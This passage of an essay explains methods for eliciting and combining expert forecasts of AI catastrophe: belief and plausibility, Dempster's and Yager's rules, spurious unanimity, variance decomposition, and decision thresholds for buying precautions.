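Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replies that if the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to justify confidence that restrictions would do harm. Englander adds that policies should also help if the risk is high.

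### Separating ignorance from chance

If the problem is that a probability doesn't show how little evidence supports it, a survey could ask about the evidence and the ignorance separately. Lohn (2026) proposes this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. You have seen a star on one of the six sides, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. "Plausibility" is what remains after you subtract the evidence against the outcome from 1. Two of the six sides are blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three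 hidden sides and would disappear if you looked at them.

An expert's opinion about catastrophe then becomes three numbers that sum to 100%: evidence for (Belief), evidence against, and ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it. Lohn shows that the two camps from 2023 could have had the same Belief in catastrophe despite their very different probabilities. The same is true of A and B.

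| Expert | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| B | 0.05% | 0.2% | 99.75% | 20% | 99.8% |

With these numbers, A and B agree on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they think they have against it. A policymaker could then ask A to explain the reassuring evidence. But many other sets of numbers would fit the same two probabilities, so organisers would have to ask the experts for theirs.

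Combining the answers is harder. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent.

| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, using Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against, using Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

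Here the conflict between one expert's evidence for catastrophe and the other's evidence against it is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 29%. Dempster's rule discards this conflict and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming.

Dempster's rule doesn't remove the need for priors either. Its 4.2% is the same result as multiplying the two experts' odds, which implicitly uses a prior of 50%. With a prior of 1% and independent evidence, the right answer would be 81%.

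Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and that it won't. Experts may answer these questions less accurately at first, because they have had less practice. Organisations have been slow to adopt such methods. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, gathered about 370 publications and found that probability still dominates, although evidence-based methods are particularly suited to gaps in knowledge.

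### Agreement for opposite reasons

A policymaker might ask experts what they would do instead of how likely catastrophe is, but their probabilities may still matter even if they all recommend the same policy. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that such agreement should not count in a policy's favor when people's reasons for supporting it contradict one another.

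Mongin imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect foreign trade to end their backward way of life. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning.

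The same thing could happen with AI policy. Suppose a proposed law would require testing the next generation of AI models for dangerous abilities. The government would halt development if the models fail and speed it up if they pass. A wants faster development and is 90% sure the models will pass. B wants a halt and is 90% sure they will fail. Compared with having no law, each values the result they want at +1 and the other result at −4.

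| | Chance of speeding up | Value of speeding up | Chance of a halt | Value of a halt | Expected value of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | +1 | 10% | −4 | +0.5 |
| B | 10% | −4 | 90% | +1 | +0.5 |
| Average of A and B | 50% | −1.5 | 50% | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Both experts support the law, but a regulator who averages their beliefs and their values should reject it. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Raiffa noticed in 1968 that this could happen on expert panels, and thought the averages were a better guide than the experts' agreement.

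Averaging values requires a common scale, which may be hard to agree on. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that doesn't need one. A policy passes only if there is a single belief under which everyone would still support it. A supports the law only if the chance of a halt is below 20%, and B only if it is above 80%. No shared belief satisfies both, so the law fails the test.

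Agreement is more meaningful when experts share the same values. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) examines rules that respect unanimity only when they do. If A and B had the same values and disagreed only about the probability of catastrophe, any pooled probability between their two estimates would support a policy that both supported.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would respect unanimity only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They prove that this condition leads to a linear combination of everyone's probabilities, which is another argument for the linear pool. But *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the condition can conflict with what everyone would prefer after sharing their private information.

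Mongin gives an example in which even agreement on a probability is misleading. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. Both say 10%. Only someone who drew a white ball would say that, because the number would then be even only if the other person also drew white. Both must therefore have drawn white, so the number is certainly even, although any average of their answers is 10%.

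### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement?

A panel can be uncertain because its members disagree or because each of them is unsure. When experts forecast a quantity, statisticians can separate the two:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central forecasts

Suppose one economist expects growth of 2% and another expects 4%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each forecast then has a variance of 1. The central forecasts each lie one point from their average of 3%, so the variance between them is also 1. Disagreement therefore accounts for half of the total variance of 2.

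The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, which ended in February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast economic indicators overall and for a scenario of rapid AI progress. The researchers divided the variance in the forecasts into four parts. The table shows the economists' results for two US indicators.

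| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy, given the pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the pace of AI progress | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI progress | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% |

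The economists disagreed far more about what AI would do to the economy than about how fast it would improve. To narrow the gap, they should probably discuss how businesses adopt new technology before they discuss AI timelines. But two economists could read the same description of rapid progress and imagine different AI systems, so some of the 16.1% may be disagreement about AI.

This calculation can mislead when the question is whether a catastrophe will happen. The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 for A and 0.16 for B, an average of 0.0805. The variance between the two experts' probabilities is only 0.0099. Disagreement accounts for 11% of the total variance of about 0.09, even though their odds differ by a factor of 250. The total would be almost the same if both experts said 10%.

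A survey about catastrophe should measure disagreement in log odds, because they reflect ratios between small probabilities. It could also measure each expert's own uncertainty by asking how far they expect their probability to move over the next year.

### Showing where the choice of pool matters

The simplest improvement is to publish the whole distribution of answers. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was 3%, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

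The economist Manski has long argued that policy analysts should report intervals instead of single predictions and use decision theory to choose between policies. Under one method, minimax regret, the regulator chooses the action whose worst mistake is smallest. If the precaution costs 5, buying it wastes 4.9 if A is right, while refusing it costs an extra 15 if B is right, so the regulator should buy it. This method avoids weighting the experts, but only the most extreme estimates affect the recommendation. If nine experts said 0.1% and one said 20%, the recommendation would be the same, although the linear pool would be only 2.1%.

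A report should also give the results of several pooling methods and show which decisions depend on the choice of method. A precaution is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above a threshold. If the precaution would prevent the catastrophe completely, the threshold is its cost divided by the loss from the catastrophe. If it would only halve the risk, the threshold is twice as high. The table shows whether the regulator should buy precautions with different thresholds.

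| Threshold | A alone (0.1%) | Geometric pool (1.6%) | Linear pool (10%) | B alone (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 1% | Don't buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 5% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| 15% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| 30% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The choice between the two pools affects the decision only when a precaution's threshold is between 1.6% and 10%. A precaution with a threshold of 0.05% is worth buying whichever expert is right, and one with a threshold of 30% is not worth buying in either case. For the tournament medians of 0.38% and 3%, the geometric pool is 1.1% and the linear pool is 1.7%, so the choice would affect far fewer decisions.

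People also need to say what their thresholds apply to. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* proposes acting on even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could still support precautions by that standard, because humanity is more likely to develop such a technology than to die from it.

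Finally, a report should state which precautions the experts assumed. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that if astronomers were sure they could deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but someone would still need to deflect the asteroids. A may likewise have said 0.1% because A expects governments to adopt the precaution. If A would say 3% without it, A should support the precaution at a threshold of 1%, although the table shows A rejecting it. Organisers should therefore ask for the probability with and without each policy being considered, much as Saeri and colleagues did with their two scenarios.
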